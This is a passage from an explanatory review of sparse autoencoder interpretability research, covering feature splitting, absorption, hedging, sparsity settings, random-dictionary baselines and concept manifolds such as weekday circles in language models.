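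Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting mostly harmless. A researcher can see the rule that separates the two latents and can combine them into a single latent for L when a task doesn't need to distinguish capitals. The first step of the absorption measure groups such latents, so it doesn't count a lower-case word as a gap in the capital-letter latent.

A latent that fires on words starting with S, except "short", has an exception that follows no spelling rule. A researcher could restore full coverage by adding the "short" latent, then the latent for the next missing word, and so on, but would first have to know which words were missing. This matters most when someone uses a latent as a detector. A latent for deceptive behaviour would be a poor safeguard if it had unknown exceptions, even if the examples that activated it most strongly were convincing.

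Splitting and absorption both involve a change from general to specific, but they support different conclusions about the model. The two L latents show that the model's activations distinguish capitals from lower-case letters, but they don't settle whether it also has a single feature for L. For "short", the ablations are direct evidence that the model has and uses the general feature.

### Hedging, and whether any width is safe

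Narrower dictionaries may absorb less, but they are more prone to a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, so it mixes parts of related features into the latents it has.

Their simplest example is an SAE with a single latent, trained on data where a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and a child feature on a fifth of those. The latent's direction contained the child as well as the parent, at about a quarter of the parent's strength, although ideally it would represent the parent alone.

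The parent's latent mixes in some of the child feature because this reduces reconstruction error. A latent for the parent alone misses the child completely on 5% of inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Adding a little of the child to the latent's direction causes a small error when the parent occurs alone but removes a larger one when both occur. If we ignore the constant offsets in the SAE, the best mixture has about 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent, and the average error falls to about 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a pure one.

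Hedging also occurs between features that tend to appear together but aren't parent and child, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent it in this case. If two features tend not to appear together, the latent for one contains a negative amount of the other. In both cases, SAEs with enough latents for both features learned them correctly.

There is no list of a real model's features to compare latents with, so the team tested for hedging by adding latents. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, a new latent for that feature should take over that part, which changes the old latent's direction. They added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. As controls, they subtracted the movement along random directions and trained a copy without the new latents for the same length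 of time. Hedging was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below. It decreased as width grew, but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

None of the widths tested avoids both hedging and absorption, and the toy models suggest that the problem is general. The toy SAE that showed absorption had four latents for four features, so an SAE with one latent for every feature could avoid hedging and still have absorption. Dictionaries for language models probably have both problems, since latents for common words can absorb general features, while rarer features have no latents of their own and get mixed into others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, recommends deliberately narrow SAEs because it assumes that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. The London boroughs missing from the dictionary of 34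 million latents make this assumption plausible.

Hedging also makes it harder to find a model's general concepts with a narrow dictionary, because a broad latent may contain fragments of several narrower features and match no concept exactly. But Shi and colleagues note that a model may itself merge features that usually occur together, in which case a merged latent describes the model correctly. For a language model, we can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether the features are merged in the model or only in the dictionary.

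### Beyond first letters

The evidence from ablation covers only one spelling task and the earlier layers of small models. By around layer 18 of 26, Gemma 2 2B has already copied the first letter from the word's token to the token where it gives its answer. Removing a latent at the word's token from that layer onward has little effect, so ablation can't show whether absorption is present there.

Chanin and colleagues suggest an alternative that works at every layer. Instead of removing a latent, it calculates the latent's share of the probe direction:

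share = (v · d) / (x · d)

Here x is the activation, d is the probe direction, and v is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. A share near 1 on "short" would mean the "short" latent supplies almost all of the S direction. This version can also include partial absorption, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the direction.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures absorption without a probe, using only labels and activations. It treats two-letter beginnings such as "st" as children of the first letter, and reports absorption on 35% of the tokens for one letter. This extends the finding to groups of words, but still only for spelling.

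Hierarchies of meaning are usually looser than those of spelling. The word "short" always starts with S, but a racket may be for tennis or squash. In the toy model, absorption was partial when the child sometimes occurred without its parent, so we might expect a parent latent to weaken more often than it fails to fire. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They measured how often a parent latent such as "tennis" is active when a child such as "tennis racket" is, and whether their strengths rise and fall together. Both complete and gradual absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies. However, they studied SAEs for images and measured only the activity of latents. Without a probe or an ablation, they could not rule out that a "tennis" latent was inactive because the network did not represent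 tennis in that picture.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) measured absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and extended the test from letters to families of concepts. Its redesigned SAE, in which a unit can have several directions, showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately. This suggests that absorption is not limited to spelling. The largest language model in any of these studies is Mistral 7B, from 2023, so it remains uncertain how much absorption occurs in dictionaries for the largest current models.

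*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on families of meaning, uses "absorption" differently, for cases where "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. The general latent replaces the specific ones in these cases, which is the reverse of what happens with "short".

Their theory compares two ways of describing an input on which k children are active. Each child's direction is the family direction plus a part of its own, of length α. Separate child latents reconstruct the input perfectly and cost λk, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. A single family latent costs only λ but loses the children's own parts, which adds an error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when

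λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For example, with two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With only one active child, using the family latent never gives a lower loss, so the formula doesn't cover "short", where one child is enough for absorption.

The formula predicted the switch in artificial data, but the evidence from a real model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues' first measure on Pythia-160M, a small language model, gave a correlation in the opposite direction from the prediction, which they traced to differences in family size. They developed a second measure on 50 word families and tested it on new ones, where the correlations were in the predicted direction at two layers (−0.61 and −0.91).

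They ruled out hedging because each latent's encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned. But hedging changes both directions in the same way, so the two could be aligned even if hedging were present. Their experiments on the model's output also don't settle the question of granularity, because adding a child direction to the model's activations raised its score for the family's name as much as adding the family direction did.

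## Would a model with fixed concepts produce the same results?

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and the strength of that support depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. In feature splitting, the latents divide differently at every width. This is evidence that the model has no fixed concepts only if a model with fixed concepts would be less likely to give split latents than a model without them.

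Let's say that a model has fixed concepts if it has a definite list of features that exists independently of any dictionary. The list may include both "dog" and "labrador". Suppose we start with a belief of 50% that a model has no such list. Suppose also, to invent some numbers, that wide dictionaries would show splitting with probability 0.99 if there were no list and 0.95 if there were one. After we observe splitting, our belief that there is no list should be

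0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Observing splitting has changed our belief by one percentage point. If a model with fixed concepts produced splitting with probability 0.2 instead of 0.95, our belief would rise to 83%.

Counting more splits does not help much. If fifty split latents were independent observations, each with the ratio 0.99 to 0.95, we would reach a probability of about 89%. But the same training objective shaped all fifty, and if it splits latents whatever the model is like, the other forty-nine add little evidence to the first.

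The inference therefore depends on how often fixed concepts would produce split latents. We can study this mathematically, by working out which dictionaries the objective favours, or experimentally, by using artificial data with known features.

### Which dictionaries are stable?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the best dictionaries must satisfy for any set of activations. The problem is to choose W, b and the activities z that minimise the average of

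‖W z + b − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

This is the usual SAE loss, where W contains the decoder directions, each of length 1, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activities. But there is no encoder, so the activities can take whichever non-negative values minimize the loss.

A dictionary is stable if no small change to it lowers the loss. If one latent still varies widely on inputs where another is off, the pair can be stable at any angle between their directions, but if it hardly varies on those inputs, only a few angles are stable.

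More precisely, let θ be the angle between the directions and m₂ the second latent's average activity over all inputs. If the second latent is sometimes off, the condition is that

−cos θ lies within the range of (z₂ − m₂) / m₂ on inputs where z₁ = 0

The scaled activity on the right is −1 when the second latent is off and 0 when it is at its average. The condition must also hold with the two latents swapped. For larger sets of latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every observed combination of activities.

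If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the scaled activity is always −1 and the range shrinks to a single point. Then cos θ must be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that has its own direction but turns on only while another is active.

We can see why by tilting the labrador direction towards the dog direction by a small amount ε and reducing the dog latent's activity by ε for every unit of labrador activity. The reconstruction stays the same. For each unit of labrador activity, the dog latent adds ε less to the penalty and the labrador latent adds only about ε cos θ more, so the total falls unless cos θ is 1. This works because the dog latent is active on every labrador, so its activity can always be reduced. If the labrador latent were sometimes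 active alone, the dog latent's activity would have to be negative on those inputs.

The dictionary can either drop "dog" and have one latent per breed, which is splitting, or keep a "dog" latent that is active only for dogs without a breed latent, which is absorption. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, so they can be stable. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

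### Where splitting ends

As the number of latents grows without limit, splitting continues until every ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a line that starts at the constant offset b and runs in one direction, so inputs on the same ray differ only in strength.

As with "blue square", one latent that points directly at an input needs less total activity than several latents that add up to it. If the dictionary has room for more latents, the loss therefore falls whenever one latent replaces several. Inputs on the same ray can share a latent, and inputs very close to b don't need one. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm.

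This argument doesn't depend on what the network represents. If a model had just 20 features, each either on or off, that could occur in any combination, its activations would lie on about a million rays. A wide enough dictionary would have a latent for each ray, even though the model had only 20 concepts. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, since researchers train them on hundreds of millions of tokens, but the example shows that the objective pushes them toward one latent per combination as width increases.

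Dorrell argues that splitting probably isn't evidence against neural networks encoding hierarchies, because dictionary learning would split a hierarchy anyway. Splitting is therefore likely if concepts are fixed, but that doesn't make fixed concepts more likely. If splitting is nearly certain whether or not concepts are fixed, observing it gives us no reason to change what we believed before.

### Do real SAEs behave like the ideal one?

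The conditions apply to a sum penalty and to activities without an encoder, whereas many current SAEs use TopK or other designs. They are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal. Dorrell tested them on an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which is rarely active on English text, was active on French text every time a certain grammatical latent was.

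So the result applies to at least one SAE with an encoder, but the test doesn't show whether GPT-2 lacks hierarchies or the SAE removed them.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found much less agreement between theory and training. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in most settings some of them formed parent and child pairs. In 200 training runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the features. No run recovered all the features, and none produced the merged parent and child direction that is optimal in the two-feature case. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave no recoveries or merges either.

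Doubling the length of training in one setting barely changed the result. Splits appeared only in the widest dictionaries, including in 5 of 20 runs in the main experiment, and these were duplicates, with two latents close to the same feature, not finer divisions of it. Plascencia concludes that theories about optimal dictionaries need not describe trained ones. The data were demanding, with up to eight features active at once on average, and the SAEs were of the most basic kind. Still, the result limits what we can infer from the mathematics alone. It also doesn't support inferring the granularity of a model's concepts from splitting, because the latents failed to match the features even though the features were fixed.

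### Planting the features

With planted features, we can see directly what SAEs do when there is a definite list of features to find. In *SynthSAEBench*, each input to the SAE is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by a random strength. The experimenter can make features correlated, hierarchical or overlapping. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for the version with 16,384 features. One compares the latents' directions with the planted directions, and the other checks whether a latent is active on the same inputs as its best-matching feature. We need both because, in absorption, a parent latent can have the right direction and still fail to activate on many inputs that contain its feature.

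In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test, with no hierarchies or correlations among the features. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on an average input, and gave each SAE the same number of latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

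When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the features were recoverable, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained, not because the data lacked definite features.

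The choice of L0 can have the same effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained SAEs on 50 correlated features set at right angles in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed several features. With an L0 of 5, hedging affected every latent. The paper suggests that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

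At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE learned the wrong dictionary but had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. In a smaller test with an average of two features present, an SAE with its L0 set to 1.8 started at the correct solution and moved away from it during training.

These features never changed, yet the latents changed with L0, so tool independence can fail even if the model has fixed concepts. The result at an L0 of 11 shows that SAEs can recover a fixed list of features under good conditions. But this data had no parent and child pairs, and in the absorption toy model, an SAE with enough latents for every feature still absorbed the parent.

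Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy data. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, since the minimum was very broad in one layer of Gemma, and they trust it more for ruling out values that are too low. Values of 100 or less had worked best in the spelling experiments on the same Gemma model, so the best L0 may depend on the task.

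### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

We can also test SAEs on a network with no learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with copies that had random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so a repeated word never had the same input twice.

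They trained an SAE on each network and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge which marked words in other passages activated the latent. In many settings the descriptions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models.

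A random network can give latents that are easy to label because text already has a sparse structure. If an input is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but z is still the same sparse vector, so an SAE can still find it. A real network also has nonlinear steps, but the team's toy experiments suggest that these preserve or increase sparsity.

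The latents differed in kind, however. In random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. One latent in an untrained network was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had accurate descriptions, such as one that covered economic development and business growth.

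Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. They also report that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in such scores between trained and random one-layer models, and that in work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues did not count how often latents split as the dictionary grew, so we don't know how much splitting a random network would show.

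### Random dictionaries, and whether they are a fair comparison

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change only the decoder and the thresholds for activity.

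Besides measuring reconstruction, they tested these SAEs mainly through probing and causal editing. In probing, a classifier could use only the single most useful latent, as in Leask and colleagues' experiments. In causal editing, the researchers changed latents to alter one fact, such as moving Paris from France to Japan, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

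| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of latents scored 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline. According to the paper, when there are tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, so an SAE can get a high probing score without learning much.

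The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, though. It compares trained SAEs with the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In the paper's statistical tests, which used three training runs per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

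The baseline with the best editing score also learns more than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, so a direction of length 1 can have a learned component of length up to 0.6 at right angles to its starting point. That is large enough to represent something about the model. When the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits that component to about 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64. These are still fairly high, so the looser limit explains only part of the result.

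Another objection is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents, so tests of single latents would be too harsh. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the best five latents, and the best baselines were still only 3% to 8% behind. Five latents is a small group, so this doesn't rule out structure spread over many more. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method.

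These baselines weaken arguments based on the labels given to latents. If a wide dictionary has a convincing latent for each breed of dog, the model may have a feature for each breed, but a partly random dictionary could also contain latents with convincing labels. This problem affects the ablations on "short" less, because they tested whether the model needed a particular direction to spell the word.

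### Observations that would tell the hypotheses apart

A better test would compare the amount of splitting with the amount we would expect if the model's concepts were fixed. Researchers could generate artificial data from a fixed list of features, with frequencies and correlations like those in language, then train dictionaries of several widths on the data and count the splits. If latents for a real model split much more than this, that would be evidence of finer structure in the model. The comparison depends on how closely the artificial features resemble real ones, which nobody knows.

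A second comparison is with an untrained network, whose weights are random. Such a network might well show the split of base64 into letters and digits, since the tokens themselves differ. It would be more surprising if it had separate latents for "the" in abstract algebra and "the" in machine learning, because that split depends on the subject of the surrounding text. A split that appears only after training must reflect something the model has learned, though this could be a combination of two features rather than a finer concept.

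Interventions on the model can be even more informative, because they don't depend on how the dictionary divides concepts into latents. Suppose researchers use a probe to find a "dog" direction, then change it in texts about many breeds. If the model has a general dog feature, the change should affect the output in much the same way for every breed, including those on which the dog latent doesn't activate. To use invented numbers, if this result had a probability of 0.8 with such a feature and 0.2 without one, seeing it would raise a 50% belief in the feature to 80%. It would support a general feature but would not show that "dog" is the privileged level.

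To test for definite membership, researchers would need to vary the strength of the dog direction gradually and measure how the later layers respond. A sudden change would suggest a boundary, while a smooth response would suggest that the model represents being a dog as a matter of degree.

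## Are some concepts continuous, with no boundaries to find?

Temperature, age and colour vary by degrees. English has separate words for red and orange, but the hues between them form a continuous range, and any boundary between them is a convention. A language model might represent colour in the same way, as a continuous curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a feature manifold. A wide dictionary would still divide the range into separate latents, but the divisions would be arbitrary because the concept itself has no boundaries.

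A model like this could still have a fixed list of features. Colour might be one item and temperature another, clearly distinct but with no boundaries inside either. Splitting "colour" into "red" and "orange" would then not be evidence of further items on the list.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. Their definition excludes features that break down into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They grouped an SAE's latents by how similar their decoder directions were, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

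In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. Among 1,000 groups ranked by how hard they were to break down, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate. Given 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. Engels and colleagues then changed the position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

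It was less clear whether the circle was continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But when they wrote "very early" before a day, Mistral's activations moved towards the previous day, and "very late" moved them towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts but doubted that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. In another test, the model had to predict an hour, such as when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Moving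 it equally far in a direction that lies off the circle and separates "late" from "early" changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but mostly not on the weekday circle.

Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. In web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

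They also moved activations steadily around the circle at an early layer. The response in later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, as we would expect if each day had a boundary. Wurgaft and colleagues had reported smooth changes in output, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

The evidence therefore favours seven distinct concepts arranged in a circle, which seven latents could describe well. Part of the step pattern comes from the weekday names among the model's possible outputs, though a weaker pattern remains without them. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding boundaries, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues left colour and other continuously varying concepts for future work.

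### Dividing a continuous circle

Suppose that hue fills a circle of radius 1 evenly, and that a dictionary has n latents pointing in evenly spaced directions. Only the nearest latent is active on each input, at the strength that gives the smallest error. If the input is at an angle φ from that latent's direction, the best strength is cos φ and the remaining error is sin φ. The worst case is an input halfway between two latents, where φ is π/n:

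largest error = sin(π/n)

If two neighbouring latents can be active together, they can exactly reconstruct an input halfway between them. But their activation strengths then add up to 1/cos(π/n), compared with 1 for a single latent that points in the input's direction.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Largest error with one latent active | Total strength for the halfway input with two active |
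|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.13 | 1.01 |

In both cases, adding latents lowers either the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty, so no particular number of latents is correct. Rotating all the latents by 10 degrees would also leave the loss unchanged. The dictionary's divisions therefore don't correspond to boundaries in the concept. By contrast, if the inputs were only seven points, like the days of the week, seven latents would reconstruct them perfectly and an eighth would add nothing.

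### When tiling crowds out other features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle like this. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, which is called tiling, and the loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. The concern is that an SAE may use its latents to tile common manifolds and have none left for rarer features.

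To find out when this would happen, they treated training as a problem of dividing N latents among features so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the resulting loss when it occurs. A discrete feature needs only one latent, and a second doesn't reduce the loss. For a manifold, the loss might fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). If β is small, the loss keeps falling slowly over a very large number of latents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is assumed to be proportional to i^−(1+α).

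If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the number of features found grows in proportion to N when β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

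Michaud and colleagues did not establish whether real dictionaries have this problem, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. Their best evidence against it came from another toy experiment. Every input on the original circle had the same strength. When strength also varied, as it does for the circles in GPT-2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

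The encoder is a likely reason. Suppose a latent's encoder subtracts 0.9 from its score, so that an input of strength 1 activates it only within 26 degrees of its direction. An input of strength 2 then activates it within 63 degrees, and one of strength 0.5 never does. The arc of directions that activates the latent therefore changes with the input's strength. This problem doesn't arise in Dorrell's argument that splitting continues until every ray has its own latent, because that argument doesn't involve an encoder.

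Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries. Tiling should produce many nearly identical decoder directions, but they found few. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours did not activate once in more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against tiling on a massive scale, but the test could miss more modest tiling. Even on a circle, it takes 26 evenly spaced latents for neighbours to exceed 0.97.

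### How SAEs represent manifolds in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and their strengths give the position on it.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own region, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

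They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added the most helpful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents needed for capture, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

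The sparsity setting affects which of these occurs. In artificial data with 48 planted manifolds, four of them present at once, capture was best when about four latents could be active. The manifolds shattered when fewer latents could be active and became diluted when many more could. The same manifold can therefore look like a set of separate concepts or a blur of overlapping ones, depending on the sparsity the researcher chooses.

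Some of the latents that respond to years were active on years with the same last digit, while others responded to the decade. This looks more like a combination of two properties, last digit and decade, than a division of a timeline into periods.

The evidence that Llama's manifolds are continuous is also limited. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth curves and surfaces for concepts such as temperature and colour. When they moved activations gradually from one value to another, the model's answers also changed gradually. But they got smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday too, which look like distinct concepts in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, so a smooth change in output is only weak evidence of a continuous concept.

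### Giving each unit several directions

If a feature needs several dimensions, one remedy is to let each unit of the dictionary have several directions. Dalili and Mahdavi first proved why ordinary latents struggle. Suppose a feature fills all directions in d dimensions, its strength is t, and at most k latents can be active on it. If k is smaller than d, keeping the error below ε requires a number of latents of at least

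C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on the error. With one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many latents for a circle (d = 2) and 32 times as many for a six-dimensional feature. Once k reaches d, splitting is no longer necessary, because d directions can reconstruct every input exactly. But they also proved that a penalty on total strength still favours adding more, for the same reason as in the last column of the table above.

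The subspace-aware SAE keeps the groups of directions that respond most strongly to each input and does not penalise the separate directions within a group. In GPT-2, one group of six directions covered days, months and years, for which an ordinary SAE had 9, 16 and 10 latents respectively.

In the first-letter test, Dalili and Mahdavi's SAEs had average absorption of 6.6% on GPT-2 and 18.3% on Mistral 7B, compared with 37.2% and 24.0% for ordinary SAEs. Other researchers had trained those ordinary SAEs on about twice as much text. The new design's advantage was smaller when Dalili and Mahdavi trained all the GPT-2 SAEs on the same data, with 4.6% absorption for theirs and 11.4% for TopK, the best of the five ordinary designs.

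One group for days, months and years may also be too coarse, because Engels and colleagues found a separate circle for each. Dalili and Mahdavi could tell the categories apart inside the group. But they acknowledge that finding a group's overall space doesn't explain how the feature's values are organised within it, so the question of granularity comes up again there.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) presents a similar design for image models, the block-sparse featurizer. In one such model, DINOv3, its blocks used about three dimensions on average. This is perhaps because visual tasks involve space, so the number may not apply to language.

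In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested this design on 128 planted features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Blocks of three directions recovered the features with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single latents. Single latents are at a disadvantage here because one direction can't reproduce a curve. Grouping the latents after training raised their score to 0.65, or to 0.59 when the features were correlated.

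The blocks still split some manifolds, though less often than ordinary latents do. A split manifold usually occupied two blocks, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 blocks in total. Yet for each feature, a single block recovered it in at least one of ten training runs, so the features themselves didn't make splitting unavoidable. Making overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Blocks also sometimes merged separate features, with up to three in one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried blocks on real models, but only image models, where most features were still split.

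### Do the finer latents occur together?

A commenter in the forum discussion of dictionary stitching proposed a test for telling continuous concepts from distinct ones. Suppose one latent in a narrow dictionary splits into three in a wider one. If the three are often active together in varying mixtures, they may be the corners of one continuous space, as red, green and blue are for colours on a screen. If they are active together as rarely as randomly chosen latents are, they look like distinct concepts that the narrow dictionary had combined in one latent.

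The test is easy to run. If two latents are independent and each is active on 1% of tokens, both should be active together on about 0.01% of tokens. A rate of 0.5% would be 50 times the rate expected by chance and would suggest mixing.

Neither result is conclusive. "Blue" and "square" also mix, although they are separate features, so mixing is better evidence of a continuous space if the latents first replaced a single broader one. Rare co-occurrence is even less conclusive, because on a continuous circle where only the nearest latent is active, no two latents ever occur together. Bhalla and colleagues treat strong mutual exclusion between latents as a possible sign that the latents tile one manifold. They searched for groups of latents that strongly exclude or accompany each other, and found some for temperature, colour and political bias.

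If a concept is continuous, ordinary text should produce activations all along the range between its latents, and later layers should respond gradually to movement along that range. For weekdays, ordinary text does not fill the range between latents, and later layers do not respond gradually to movement along it.

### How many concepts are continuous?

Nobody knows what share of a language model's concepts is continuous. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more interpretable multi-dimensional features. There might be few of them, most might need more than two dimensions, or the method might have missed them. The last explanation is plausible because the method grouped latents by how similar their directions were, and in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, grouping this way failed for the latents for colours, days and temperature.

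Published examples can't settle the question because researchers choose them for their clear shapes. Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as ubiquitous, but they started with concepts they expected to vary continuously. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes its main examples as cherry-picked after about an hour of selection. Among four latents shown without selection, one combined words like "world" and "global" with unrelated words like "believe" and "think". Estimating how common continuous concepts are would require a random sample of a model's concepts, drawn in a way that doesn't depend on how a dictionary has already divided them.

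## Do the same features recur across different dictionaries?

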